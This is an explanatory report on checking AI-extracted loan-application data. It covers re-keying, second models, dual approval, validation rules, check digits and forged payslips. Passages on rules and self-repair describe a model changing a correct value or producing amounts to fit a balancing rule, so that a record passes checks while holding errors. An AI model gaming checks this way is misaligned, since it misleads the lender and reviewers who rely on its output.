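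$$(1-p)\,L\,(d_B - d_F) > R_B - R_F$$

No published figures compare these costs in a bank, so this example uses the ratios from the student experiment. If reviewing a pre-filled field costs $0.50 and catches 70% of errors, re-keying it would cost about $0.73. Re-keying would also catch 87.5% of errors, because the experiment's ratio of 2.4 cuts the share missed from 30% to 12.5%. In the running example, about 14% of the fields in the review queue are wrong, so re-keying would save money on any queued field where an error costs more than about $9. That includes income, at $500 per error, but not the middle name, at $2.

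Suppose the lender also treats three of the 20 fields as critical: gross monthly income, the closing bank balance and date of birth. Staff could re-key these in every file, whatever their confidence scores, and review the pre-filled values for the other fields in the queue. The table is for 10,000 files, assuming errors are spread evenly across fields.

| Design | Staff cost | Errors left in the three critical fields | Errors left in the other 17 |
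|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-filled review of the queue | $15,000 | 448 | 2,542 |
| Blind re-keying of the queue | $21,750 | 336 | 1,902 |
| Pre-filled review of the queue and of every critical field | $27,750 | 270 | 2,542 |
| Blind re-keying of every critical field, pre-filled review of the rest of the queue | $34,500 | 112 | 2,542 |
| Blind re-keying of all 200,000 fields | $145,000 | 112 | 638 |

The mixed design costs $19,500 more than the design in the first row and removes 336 errors from the critical fields, or about $58 per error. Slightly more than half of that reduction comes from having a person look at every critical field, and the rest from hiding the machine's value. Having a second person settle the roughly 1,000 mismatches at $0.50 each would add another $500.

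The result depends heavily on the detection rates. If pre-filled review leaves only 20% more errors than re-keying, as in the summary of the 2013 paper, re-keying catches 75% of errors instead of 87.5%. The mixed design would then leave 225 errors in the critical fields. Hiding the value would cost $150 for each additional error caught. That is still worthwhile for an income field, but not for one where an error costs $25.

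Re-keying works best for fields with one exact answer, such as amounts, dates and account numbers. Free text creates too many false mismatches, because a keyer may type "Acme Ltd" where the extractor has "Acme Limited (Payroll)", and both can be acceptable. Gartlehner and colleagues found that their two methods disagreed on 22.8% of items, but the methods' error rates of 9.0% and 11.0% add up to only 20.0%. If all these rates cover the same items, the methods disagreed on at least 2.8% of items without either answer counting as wrong.

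### Could a second model replace the second keyer?

A second language model can also read the document without seeing the first model's answer. Software then compares the two values and sends only the mismatches to a person. ExtractConf similarly uses disagreement between paired readings as one input to a confidence score. A second model could read every field in every file for much less than the cost of having people type them, but it catches only errors that it doesn't repeat.

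Two models that receive the same OCR text will probably agree on a digit that the OCR software misread, so nobody will look at the field. A second model that works from the page image could read the digit correctly, but it may still confuse monthly pay with the year-to-date total if the columns are badly labelled. Running the same model again is an even less independent check, as the repeated wrong answers in the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues suggest.

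In the running example, the extractor gets 300 of 10,000 gross monthly income values wrong. Suppose the second model also gets 300 wrong and 120 of its errors are identical to the first model's. If the other errors don't overlap, the software finds 360 mismatches. Settling them costs $180 at $0.50 each and leaves 120 errors if people always settle them correctly. Human keyers would leave about 38 errors at a cost of $7,250. They would remove 82 more errors at an extra cost of about $86 each, before counting the cost of running the model. For an income field with a $500 loss per error, the lender should still pay for human keying. For most other fields, the second model would be better value.

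The choice depends on how many errors the two models share, and the figure of 120 used here is invented. A lender can measure the overlap by having people establish the correct values for a set of documents and counting how many of the extractor's errors the second model repeats exactly. Average accuracy isn't enough to choose a second model, because a less accurate model that makes different errors may expose more of the extractor's mistakes than a more accurate one that fails on the same payslips. The less accurate model will also create more mismatches for people to settle.

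The correct values must come from the documents themselves. Paulsen and colleagues treated a value as correct when single entry, double entry and the scanning software all agreed, so an error common to all three would have counted as correct. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a plan for a study of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its main comparison has the same weakness, because the researchers intend to check only the items on which the two methods disagree.

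The researchers also plan to test whether the model can find and correct its own extraction errors. They will give it some of its past extractions, including correct items and known errors of varying seriousness, and ask it to check them against the original papers. If it misses an error, they will point to the item and ask again. They say it is unknown whether language models can do this reliably, and the study has no results yet.

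## Does approval by a second person add an independent check?

Banks have long required one employee to approve what another has prepared, and a lender can apply the same rule to data that a model has extracted. The second approval removes errors only if the approver catches some that the first check missed. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where two nurses must often check the same dose of medicine. In a large study of one children's hospital, nurses carried out only 1% of the required double-checks independently.

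### Who is the maker when a model reads the payslip?

Kayhan (2024) of Citi recommends maker-checker control because everyone eventually makes mistakes and a second person may notice something suspicious. The control guards against employees mistyping an amount or deliberately paying an accomplice. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Control and Mitigation* warns that people with conflicting duties may be able to hide losses, errors or inappropriate actions if nobody else has to take part.

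A bank can meet the usual requirements for a second approval without any approver opening a payslip. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Internal Control Framework* lists four measures under the "four-eyes" principle: segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures. Only cross-checking clearly involves comparing an entry with something else. *Four Eyes Principle*, an entry in the online Open Risk Manual, gives credit approval as the classic example and describes the control as relatively simple to set up. The bank adds qualified people to an approval list and requires more than one signature.

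When a clerk types income from a payslip and a colleague checks the entry against the page, two people have read the document. If a model replaces the clerk and the bank keeps the same two steps, at most one person has read it. The risk of fraud also shifts from the clerk to the reviewer, who can overwrite a correct 3,450 with 8,450, and later steps may not catch the change. Anyone who changes a value becomes its maker, so a second person should approve the change.

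### What the approver can see

Suppose a lender sends all 10,000 gross monthly incomes in a batch to staff, and 300 of them are wrong. Anyone who compares an income with the payslip catches 70% of the errors. An approver who sees only the completed record catches, say, 10%, because they can spot an error only when the income looks impossible or conflicts with something else in the record. These figures are illustrative.

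| Arrangement after the model's extraction | People who read the payslip | Wrong incomes left |
|---|---|---|
| Approver sees only the record | 0 | 270 |
| Approver opens the payslip | 1 | 90 |
| Reviewer opens the payslip, approver sees only the record | 1 | 81 |
| Both open the payslip and their misses are unrelated | 2 | 27 |
| Both open the payslip and miss the same errors | 2 | 90 |

In the first arrangement, the system can log a maker and a checker for every income even though nobody has looked at a payslip. An income of 8,450 is plausible for a mortgage applicant, so the approver has no reason to question it. An approver who signs a whole file may also be signing for auto-accepted fields, which average 17 of the 20 in the running example.

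### The arithmetic of two checks

If two people each miss 30% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, uses the same example: a second person raises detection from 70% to 91%, and a third would raise it to 97.3%. If the two people miss exactly the same errors, the second adds nothing and 30% still get through. In general,

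$$\text{share missed by both} = (1-d_1)(1-d_{2|1})$$

where $d_1$ is the first person's detection rate and $d_{2|1}$ is the share of the first person's misses that the second person catches. An approver's ordinary detection rate says little about $d_{2|1}$, because the errors that remain may be the hardest ones.

In the running example, reviewers receive 30,000 fields, of which 4,300 are wrong. Reviewing the whole queue a second time at $0.50 a field costs another $15,000.

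| Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches | Missed by both | Errors left in the queue | Cost per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9% | 387 | $17 |
| 35% | 19.5% | 839 | $33 |
| 0% | 30% | 1,290 | – |

If each error costs $25, the second review pays for itself only if it catches at least 47% of the errors the first one missed. At the costs and detection rates assumed in the previous section, blind re-keying of the same queue would cost $21,750 in total and leave about 538 errors. Two pre-filled reviews cost $30,000, and the second would have to catch 58% of the first reviewer's misses to leave as few errors.

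Two reviewers can miss the same errors even when they never communicate. The workers tested by Beck and colleagues missed 69% of the errors that broke a rule but far fewer of the others. If 50% of errors are altered digits, 40% are values from the wrong cell and 10% break a rule, one reviewer would miss about 25% overall. Squaring that overall rate suggests that two reviewers would both miss 6.3%. Squaring the rate for each type of error instead shows that both would miss 48% of the rule errors but only 3% of the altered digits, which gives 8.5% overall. More than half of the errors missed by both would be rule errors, so a second reviewer who knows the lender's income rules would help more than one with the same gaps as the first.

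### Double-checks in hospitals

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US patient-safety organisation, distinguishes two kinds of double-check in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* (2019). In an independent check, two people check separately and neither knows the other's result. In a primed check, they work together or one suggests what the other should find. A screen that shows the approver a value of 8,450 marked "accepted" primes the approver, just as a nurse primes a colleague by reading out the expected dose.

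In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who didn't know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the observations with patients' records to find errors. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses gave 36 of these an independent check (1.0%) and 3,296 a primed one (92.5%). The other 231 had an incomplete check or none.

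Where policy required a double-check, the odds of an error were 11% lower when it was done, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. The comparison was imprecise because very few doses went without a full check. Only 36 checks were independent, which is too few to show whether independence helped.

Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which policy didn't require it. These doses had 29% lower odds of an error, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps nurses think harder about a check they choose to make. They may also have made these checks when the ward was quiet, which could have reduced errors anyway. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

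Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm. They rated only three as good quality. Of these, one found a significant reduction in errors, one didn't, and the third measured only how often staff followed the policy. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether checks were independent or primed.

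ISMP replied that all seven studies that compared error rates had found fewer errors with double-checking, although it accepted that many had weak methods. Douglass and colleagues (2018) planted a wrong drug and a wrong dose in a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. With a single check, 54% noticed the wrong drug, compared with 100% with a double-check. For the wrong dose, the figures were 9% and 33%. The trial was so small that the dose result could be due to chance, and the two groups handled different drugs, which may have affected how careful they were. ISMP treats the trial as support for double-checking, whereas Koyama and colleagues count it as showing no significant association. ISMP also notes that some experienced nurses talked a less experienced colleague out of acting on a suspected error. The same could happen between a team leader and a junior analyst.

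McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence for independence in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*. They had 198 people work in pairs to spot misrouted trains during a 32-minute simulation. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. People also did better when they only had to match information than when they had to analyse and combine it. Comparing a date of birth with a passport is a matching task, while working out a self-employed applicant's income is closer to analysis.

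An approver's signature doesn't show how much they checked. In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), a hospital simulation, staff completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. The most common was the dosage, which 48% checked. In lending, the equivalent would be an approver who looks only at the income before signing off all 20 fields.

### Does a second checker make people less careful?

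Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task in a group than alone. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, studied it in an error-checking task. According to Cymek's summary, people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but those who followed a less reliable colleague didn't. An approver whose reviewers are usually right is in the same position as the people who followed a highly reliable colleague.

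Cymek's earlier paper, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), found that people who shared the job of monitoring an automated system made fewer cross-checks and detected 25% fewer failures than people working alone. The combined results of a pair were no better than those of one person. When people sharing the job expected feedback on their own performance, each did about as well as someone working alone, and the pair together did better. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* also found that people who shared the task checked less, and that expecting individual feedback reduced this effect.

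The 2024 experiments are more encouraging. Participants searched blurred images for the letter E, which appeared in 10% of them. In the first experiment, neither member of a pair could see the other's marks. People working alone found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%. The first and second members found 50% and 46% on their own, so unrelated misses would have given the pairs about 73%. Their checks were therefore close to independent. (The partners' computers weren't really connected, and Cymek combined their results afterwards.)

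In the second experiment, second inspectors saw marks that were presented as a partner's but were scripted. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the gap between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. In the last quarter of the images, the script marked none of the nine targets. Second inspectors found 34% of them and people working alone found 36%, so there was little sign that the earlier, reliable marks had made second inspectors careless.

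For a lender, the experiment's main limitation is that the script never marked a wrong letter. Second inspectors could miss a target the script had left unmarked, but they couldn't approve a false mark, which is the mistake an approver makes by accepting a misread income. The experiment also lasted about an hour. In an earlier study where participants had other tasks to do at the same time, second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's ratings checked substantially less. Approvers with a long queue and other duties may work in conditions closer to those of the earlier study.

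In a 2023 experiment, people inspected circuit boards that a robot had already inspected, which is the closest comparison to a model acting as maker. The British Psychological Society reports that participants who worked with the robot looked for defects less attentively than those who worked alone, even though they believed they had taken responsibility for the task. They may have looked at the boards without consciously processing what they saw. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, the researchers expect motivation to fall more in long, routine shifts with little feedback, but they caution that this needs testing with skilled workers in real jobs.

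### Why keep an approval that catches few errors?

Even a weak second approval can deter fraud, because a dishonest employee often has to get past it many times. If an approver has a 10% chance of spotting each falsified income, an employee who falsifies 20 has an 88% chance of being caught at least once, assuming the chances are independent. At the same detection rate, nine in ten honest mistakes would stay in the records. But repeated attempts add little risk if approvers never open the payslip and the false income looks plausible. The deterrent also fails if the approver is involved in the fraud.

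An approval also records who accepted a value and when, which lets a bank trace a bad decision and find other files the same person approved. It can make one person answerable for the result if the bank has decided what each signature means. Otherwise, the reviewer can rely on the approver to catch mistakes while the approver assumes the reviewer has already read the payslip. Conte and Jacobs found that a backup could strengthen or obscure accountability, and that accountability increased accuracy and the time spent on the task.

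A lender can get these benefits without having a second person approve every field. ISMP recommends a few well-placed independent checks, because staff often lack time to do a large number properly. A lender could require a second approval for any income figure that a reviewer has changed or that only just qualifies the applicant for the loan.

### Making the approver check the document

The approver should form a view before seeing the first decision. If the screen hides only the reviewer's decision, both people still see the machine's 8,450 and may overlook the same error. For the most important fields, the screen should hide the machine's value too, which turns the second approval into blind re-keying. Hiding the first result may not help much in every setting. Cymek cites a Dutch study of breast screening in which it improved detection only marginally and slightly increased false alarms.

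The lender can also require the approver to mark the place on the page that supports the value. If the extractor took the year-to-date total and the approver marks the monthly column, the software can flag the mismatch. The approver has to find the place without help, because an approver can click an area the software has already highlighted without reading it.

Finally, the lender can track how often each approver disagrees with the first reviewer. In the running example, 4.3% of the fields in the queue are still wrong after a reviewer has caught 70% of the errors. An approver who catches 70% of those should correct about 30 of every 1,000 fields. Two corrections per 1,000 would suggest that the approver isn't reading the documents, or that the reviewers are much better than the lender thought. Seeded errors can help the lender tell which is true. Someone also has to check a sample of the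 disagreements against the documents, because an approver can raise the count by changing correct values.

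## Which errors can fixed rules and comparison between documents catch?

A fixed rule, such as a test that net pay equals gross pay minus deductions, costs almost nothing to run, so a lender can apply it to every field, including the auto-accepted ones that reviewers never see. There are four kinds of rule. Format and range rules test whether a value is possible. Check-digit rules test whether one digit of an account number matches the value calculated from the others. Arithmetic rules test whether the amounts in one document add up, and cross-document rules compare a value with evidence elsewhere in the file. Format and range rules usually miss wrong incomes, because 8,450 and 3,450 are both possible amounts, and check-digit rules can't be used because incomes have no check digit.

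### Format and range

A format rule rejects a birth date of 31 February. A range rule can catch errors in routing numbers, the nine-digit codes that identify US banks. The American Bankers Association's *Routing Number Policy & Procedures* (2026) lists 01 to 12 as the opening digits for banks and 21 to 32 for older numbers issued to savings institutions. The routing number for an applicant's account should therefore start with one of only 24 of the 100 possible two-digit combinations. If the OCR software reads an opening 03 as 83, the lender's software can reject the number.

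*Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact on data* (Mauri, Karampoiki and colleagues, 2008) tested range rules on 6,446 medical questionnaires that one person had typed into a database. Electronic filters flagged unlikely answers, such as a first birth before 18 or after 40, and staff checked these against the paper forms. They also checked 800 questionnaires chosen at random.

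| Question | Errors among flagged answers | Errors among randomly checked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 11 of 416 (2.6%) | 1 of 800 (0.1%) |
| Number of children | 12 of 223 (5.4%) | 9 of 800 (1.1%) |
| Age at marriage (women only) | 5 of 336 (1.5%) | 15 of 424 (3.5%) |

For the first two questions, a flagged answer was much more likely to be wrong than a random one. Mauri and colleagues describe the result for the third question as a positive trend that wasn't statistically significant, but by their counts the filter did worse than random checking. On all three questions, more than 94% of the flags were false alarms.

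These percentages measure how often a check found an error, not what share of all errors the filters found. If 3.5% of marriage ages were wrong, about 120 of the 3,462 women had a wrong one in the database, and the filter found five of them. By the same method, it found roughly a fifth of the errors in the number of children. The random sample contained only one wrong age, which is too few for an estimate. Filters can miss errors that look normal, such as a marriage age of 27 entered as 24 or a slightly wrong salary.

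### Check digits

A check digit lets software detect a misread account number without any other document. Microsoft's *Bank_US::calcRoutingNumberCheckDigit Method [AX 2012]*, a manual page for accounting software, gives the steps for a US routing number. The software multiplies the first eight digits by the weights 3, 7, 1, 3, 7, 1, 3 and 7, adds the results, and subtracts the total from the next multiple of 10. BankersOnline uses 03100117 as an example:

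| Digit | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Product | 0 | 21 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 49 |

The products add up to 75, so the check digit is 80 − 75 = 5 and the full number is 031001175.

Misreading one digit changes the total by the size of the misreading times 3, 7 or 1. None of these weights shares a factor with 10, so the change is never a multiple of 10 and the check always fails, as it should. Swapping two neighbouring digits $a$ and $b$, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, changes the total by

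$$(w_1 - w_2)(b - a)$$

Neighbouring weights differ by 2, 4 or 6, so swapping two neighbouring digits that differ by 5 changes the total by a multiple of 10, and the check misses the swap. For example, the digits 1 and 6 with weights 3 and 7 add 45 to the total. In the order 6 and 1, they add 25, which ends in the same digit. The check misses 10 of the 90 possible swaps of two different digits.

Changing the weights wouldn't close this gap. Kirtland (2016), in *Secure Data Transmission*, explains that a weight must share no factor with 10 to catch every single-digit error, so all the weights must be odd. Any two odd weights differ by an even number, so the same swaps would still go undetected. Kirtland reports that single-digit errors make up 79.1% of errors in identification numbers and swaps of neighbouring digits 10.2%, so the gap lets through only about 1% of all errors. OCR software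 probably swaps digits less often than people do, which would make that share smaller.

The International Bank Account Number (IBAN) avoids the problem by using 97, a prime number. According to SWIFT's *IBAN Registry* (2024), an IBAN has a country code, two check digits and an account number whose length is fixed for each country. To test the registry's Austrian example, AT611904300234573201, software moves the first four characters to the end and replaces letters with numbers (A is 10, B is 11 and so on to T, which is 29). This gives 1904300234573201102961, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97, as every valid IBAN must. If the OCR software misreads the last digit of the account number as 7, the remainder is 66, so the check fails.

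Swapping two neighbouring digits changes the long number by 9 times their difference, times a power of ten. The result is never a multiple of 97, so the check catches every such swap, including swaps of digits that differ by 5. A completely garbled IBAN of the right length has about a 1 in 97 chance of passing, compared with 1 in 10 for a routing number.

A valid check digit doesn't show that the account belongs to the applicant. It also doesn't protect against forgery, because a forger can calculate a valid one. The international standards body ISO (2003) excludes systems for detecting deliberate falsification from its standard for check characters.

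### Arithmetic within a document

A bank statement contains its own test. In the notation of *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, the balance at the end of a period is

$$B_t = B_{t-1} + C_t - D_t + J_t$$

where $B_{t-1}$ is the opening balance, $C_t$ is money paid in, $D_t$ is money paid out and $J_t$ covers any adjustments. With no adjustments, a statement might read 4,210.55 + 6,300.00 − 5,875.20 = 4,635.35. If the extractor returns a closing balance of 4,653.35, the two sides differ by 18.00.

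The size of the gap can suggest the type of error. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of 9, because $(10a + b) - (10b + a) = 9(a - b)$. Here 18 is 9 × 2, and the swapped digits, 3 and 5, differ by 2. A 3 misread as an 8 leaves a gap of 5, 50, 500 or 5,000. However, about one gap in nine is divisible by 9 by chance. The equation also can't show which of the four amounts is wrong, so software should send all of them to the reviewer.

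The same kind of rule catches the error on the smudged payslip, which the model's confidence scores missed. If gross pay is 3,450, deductions are 840 and net pay is 2,610, misreading the gross as 8,450 leaves a gap of 5,000, however confident the model is. But the rule misses the error if the extractor takes all three amounts from the year-to-date column. In February that column might show 6,900, 1,680 and 5,220, which also balance exactly, and 6,900 is a believable monthly salary.

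### Comparing income across documents

Comparison with other documents can catch the February error. Suppose the applicant's tax form for last year shows earnings of 40,200, an average of 3,350 a month, and the employer pays 2,610 into the applicant's bank account each month. The lender requires net pay to match the deposit exactly and gross pay to be within 10% of the tax form's monthly average.

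| Value extracted as monthly gross pay | Compared with the tax form | Extracted net pay | Compared with the deposit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,450 (correct) | 3% higher | 2,610 | Equal | Passes |
| 8,450 (misread digit) | 152% higher | 2,610 | Equal | Fails on gross pay |
| 6,900 (year-to-date column) | 106% higher | 5,220 | 2,610 too high | Fails on both |

The 3% difference in the first row could be an ordinary pay rise. Larger differences can also be legitimate, because the applicant may have changed jobs, taken unpaid leave or earned overtime, or the employer may have left pension contributions out of taxable pay. Some employees have their wages split between two accounts, and their payslips would fail an exact match with deposits even if the extractor had read everything correctly.

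Software can allow for some of these differences without a wider tolerance. If the applicant started work in July and the tax form shows 20,700, dividing by 12 gives 1,725 a month, but dividing by the six months worked gives 3,450. Someone paid every two weeks receives 26 payments a year, so doubling one payment understates monthly income by about 8%. These adjustments depend on other extracted fields, such as the start date and pay frequency, so an error in one of them can trigger a false alarm about a correct salary.

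### Results with language models

Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, tested rules on receipts read by language models. Their software checked that each value appeared in the OCR text and that related amounts agreed to within 0.5%. These are the results for Ministral-8B, a small model they had trained on labelled receipts from two public collections:

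| | CORD | SROIE |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts that passed the checks | 85% | 46% |
| Fully correct among all receipts | 74% | 17% |
| Fully correct among those that passed | 84% | 25% |

The receipts that passed the checks had clearly better extractions, but one in six from CORD and three in four from SROIE still contained an error. Each receipt could have dozens of fields, so requiring every field to be correct is a strict standard. Hemmer and colleagues attribute the missed errors partly to the software skipping an equation if an amount was missing and filling in some missing totals from the other values. A total calculated from the line items will always agree with them. For an important field, a lender should therefore treat a rule that couldn't run as a reason for review.

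Tolerances also need to suit the document. A 0.5% tolerance allows for rounding on a receipt, but bank balances should agree to the cent. On the bank statement above, a 0.5% tolerance would allow a gap of about 23, so the check would miss the swapped digits.

The check against OCR text can reject a correct value. If the OCR software misreads 3,450 as 8,450 but a model working from the page image reads it correctly, the correct figure fails because it isn't in the OCR text. Hemmer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but say it caused no significant problems in practice, because OCR errors are fairly rare on such documents.

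The evidence from a bank is less favourable to rules. *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, by researchers at the Singapore bank OCBC, combined 34 measurements into a confidence score for invoices and advertising order forms. Eight came from checks on formats, ranges, check digits, arithmetic and agreement with a second model, and together accounted for only about 12% of the influence on the score. According to the paper, the rules themselves added little because the wrong values were well formed and the documents had no identifiers with check digits, but rules should help more on documents with IBANs.

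Another possible reason is that the prompt included the rule that the gross total equals the net total plus tax. A model given this rule may produce amounts to fit it, which would make the rule a weaker test, although the prompt also required amounts exactly as printed.

Some systems nevertheless treat a passed rule as near proof that a value is correct. The *MADP* invoice pipeline raises a field's confidence almost to certainty when its arithmetic checks pass, even if the model's own confidence was only moderate. The February payslip could bypass review under that setting, because its three wrong amounts all came from the same column and so would pass the checks. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) reports that 93% of one extractor's outputs and 80% of another's passed consistency checks, but these rates don't measure how many values were correct.

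### Errors that satisfy the rules

When an extractor takes several values from the same wrong row or column, the error is hard to catch because the values are consistent with one another. If one statement covers a current account and a savings account, the extractor may wrongly take all four amounts from the savings account, and the balance equation will still hold. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) proposes looking for each value beside an expected label, so that a number that appears in the document but is assigned to the wrong field scores lower. The OCBC system also compares a value's position with where that field appeared on similar past documents. Its position and layout measurements had about four times the influence of its rules and second model combined. Position checks would not catch the misread 8,450, because it is in the right place.

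Comparison between documents can't catch an error in a field that appears in only one of them. A job title, for example, may appear only in an employer's letter, so there is nothing else in the file to check it against. A lender can ask for another document, but this is only worth the trouble for important fields.

Comparison also fails when an error has been copied into every source. A payroll department that enters the wrong salary may repeat it on the payslip and the tax form, and pay the employee that amount. Lenders can create this problem themselves if their software fills in the application form from the payslip. The form will then repeat the misread 8,450, and a later comparison will find no mismatch. The lender should therefore record where each value came from and compare only values from separate sources. Even then, an applicant may have forged all the documents to match.

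### Letting the model repair its own values

When a record fails a rule, software can report the failure to the model and ask it to try again. This is risky because many wrong answers may satisfy the rule. Suppose the model reads the closing balance of 4,635.35 correctly but misreads the withdrawals of 5,875.20 as 5,375.20. The equation now gives a closing balance of 5,135.35. If told to make the figures balance, the model could change the correct closing balance to match. The record would then pass the rule with two errors instead of one, and nothing would alert a reviewer.

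Check digits have the same weakness. If a routing number fails the check, changing any one of its nine digits to a particular value will make it pass. Even if the extractor misread only one digit, eight of those nine changes give the wrong routing number.

Hemmer and colleagues tested a milder form of retrying, in which Pixtral-12B, a small model without extra training, read each receipt up to 16 times and the software kept a version that passed. On SROIE, the share of receipts that passed rose from 19.9% to 51.2%. The F1 score for the passing receipts, which penalises both wrong and missing values, fell from 45.4 to 41.9, and none of those receipts was fully correct. The repeated readings used more randomness, which may explain some of the decline.

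A lender can safely let a model reread the page if the software doesn't give it the value that would satisfy the rule. The lender should keep the original value and send any changed one to a reviewer. Reviewers need a similar safeguard, since students in a study by Barchard and colleagues sometimes made two versions match each other instead of the original sheet. A screen that clears the warning once the numbers balance could lead reviewers to make the same mistake.

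### The work created by false alarms

Correctly extracted data can still break a rule. After Hemmer and colleagues corrected the reference answers for their receipts by hand, 3.5% of the receipts in CORD and 4.5% in SROIE still broke one. The most common cause was software that confused decimal points with commas. Other causes were discounts the rules didn't cover, faded or cropped amounts, and arithmetic errors on the receipts themselves.

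False alarms add up when a lender uses many rules. *LAVA* (2026), a system for auditing financial documents, uses several dozen and particularly emphasizes avoiding false alarms, which cause costly investigations, delays and loss of trust. Complex cases or exceptions made up about 10% to 25% of its tests. If each of 36 rules wrongly flags 2% of files and the flags are independent, 52% of files will have at least one false alarm. If each of those files takes 45 seconds to review, *MADP*'s average for a flagged invoice, a batch of 10,000 files will need about 65 hours of review for false alarms.

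The tolerance determines much of this load. In the running example, 300 of 10,000 gross monthly incomes are wrong. The table uses invented figures for how many incomes a comparison with the tax form would flag. It assumes that reviewers correct 70% of the errors they see and that each review costs $0.50.

| Tolerance | Wrong incomes flagged | Correct incomes flagged | Share of flags that are errors | Review cost | Errors corrected |
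|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 210 | 291 | 42% | $251 | 147 |
| 10% | 240 | 970 | 20% | $605 | 168 |
| 5% | 255 | 1,940 | 12% | $1,098 | 179 |

Tightening the tolerance from 25% to 10% costs about $17 for each extra error corrected, and tightening it from 10% to 5% costs about $47. Both are well below the $500 that a wrong income costs on average. However, the second change also sends 970 more correct incomes to reviewers. If reviewers wrongly alter 1% of those, they add about ten errors while correcting about ten or eleven. The errors they correct are also small, and matter only to applicants close to the income limit.

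Reviewers may also stop taking warnings seriously. Garza and colleagues expect automatic checks at data entry to be more effective than visual checks by people, but warn that alert fatigue may make them impractical in hospital record systems, where clinical warnings often have to take priority. A lender can limit this problem by recording how often each rule's flags lead to a correction and by checking a sample of dismissed flags against the documents. Without the sample, it might switch off a useful rule because reviewers had started to ignore it.

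## Does a confident extraction say anything about whether a document is genuine?

A confidence score is an estimate of whether the extractor returned what the page shows. If an applicant changes the gross pay on a payslip from 3,450 to 8,450 and the new figure is clear, the extractor should return 8,450 with a score close to 1. It doesn't check whether the employer really pays that much.

### Correct readings of false figures

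Suppose an extractor reads 99.5% of gross monthly incomes correctly, 2% of payslips are forged, and misreadings are equally common on genuine and forged ones. The share of incomes that are both correctly read and from a genuine payslip is 0.995 × 0.98, or about 97.5%. For 10,000 applicants:

| | Read correctly | Misread |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine payslip | 9,751 | 49 |
| Forged payslip | 199 | 1 |

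A stricter threshold sends more of the 50 misread incomes to reviewers. It doesn't help with the 200 forged payslips, because a reviewer who only checks the reading will accept a forged figure that was read correctly. Even a perfect extractor would leave the share at 98%.

Most of the checks described so far cannot detect a forged document because they only compare the extracted value with the page. If a forged payslip shows 8,450, a reviewer will approve that number, a keyer will type it, and a second model will extract it. Comparing documents can expose the forgery, but only if the applicant's file contains a contradiction. Quality assurance that compares values with the page will count the forged income as correct, so the lender's measured accuracy stays at 99.5%. A classifier trained on those results will also learn from forged values labelled as correct.

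The 2% is illustrative, and the available estimates vary widely. *Proptech Rides to the Fight Against AI-Driven Rental and Mortgage Fraud* (Russo, 2026) cites an estimate by the data company Cotality that 1 in 118 US mortgage applications, or 0.8%, shows signs of fraud. The Paypers' *Ocrolus, Resistant AI target document fraud* reports suspicious activity in about 12% of loan applications at Ocrolus, which sells fraud detection to lenders. The two companies probably count different things in different kinds of loan, and neither figure measures proven forgery.

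### Why a forgery may skip review

A payslip altered on a computer can be sharp, while a genuine one may arrive as a photograph of creased paper. Scores that depend on image sharpness or OCR quality, such as ExtractConf's, could therefore be higher for the forgery. The system would then accept the income on the forged payslip and send the genuine payslip to a reviewer.

High extraction confidence is probably not evidence that a document is genuine, but this is an inference, because no published study appears to have compared confidence scores on genuine and forged documents. *AIForge-Doc* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support. The researchers built a collection of receipts and forms in which AI tools had altered one item, usually a number. They discarded forgeries if OCR software found no text in the altered area, and checked by eye that the altered text was legible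 in all 812 forgeries in the test set. Someone trying to deceive a lender would also want the false figure to be readable.

However, many honest applicants download their payslips as clean PDFs, which should get confidence scores as high as a forgery's, so the effect depends on how genuine documents reach the lender. The table uses invented acceptance rates for the same 10,000 incomes.

| Genuine incomes accepted | Forged incomes accepted | Forged share of accepted incomes | Forged incomes sent to reviewers |
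|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 2.0% | 30 of 1,500 |
| 85% | 95% | 2.2% | 10 of 1,480 |
| 60% | 90% | 3.0% | 20 of 3,940 |

In the last two rows, a stricter threshold cuts accepted forgeries from 190 to 180, but their share of accepted incomes rises from 2.2% to 3.0% because the threshold removes far more genuine payslips. Reviewers would also see only one forgery in every 150 to 200 incomes, and people tend to miss things that rare.

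### What authorities and lenders have found

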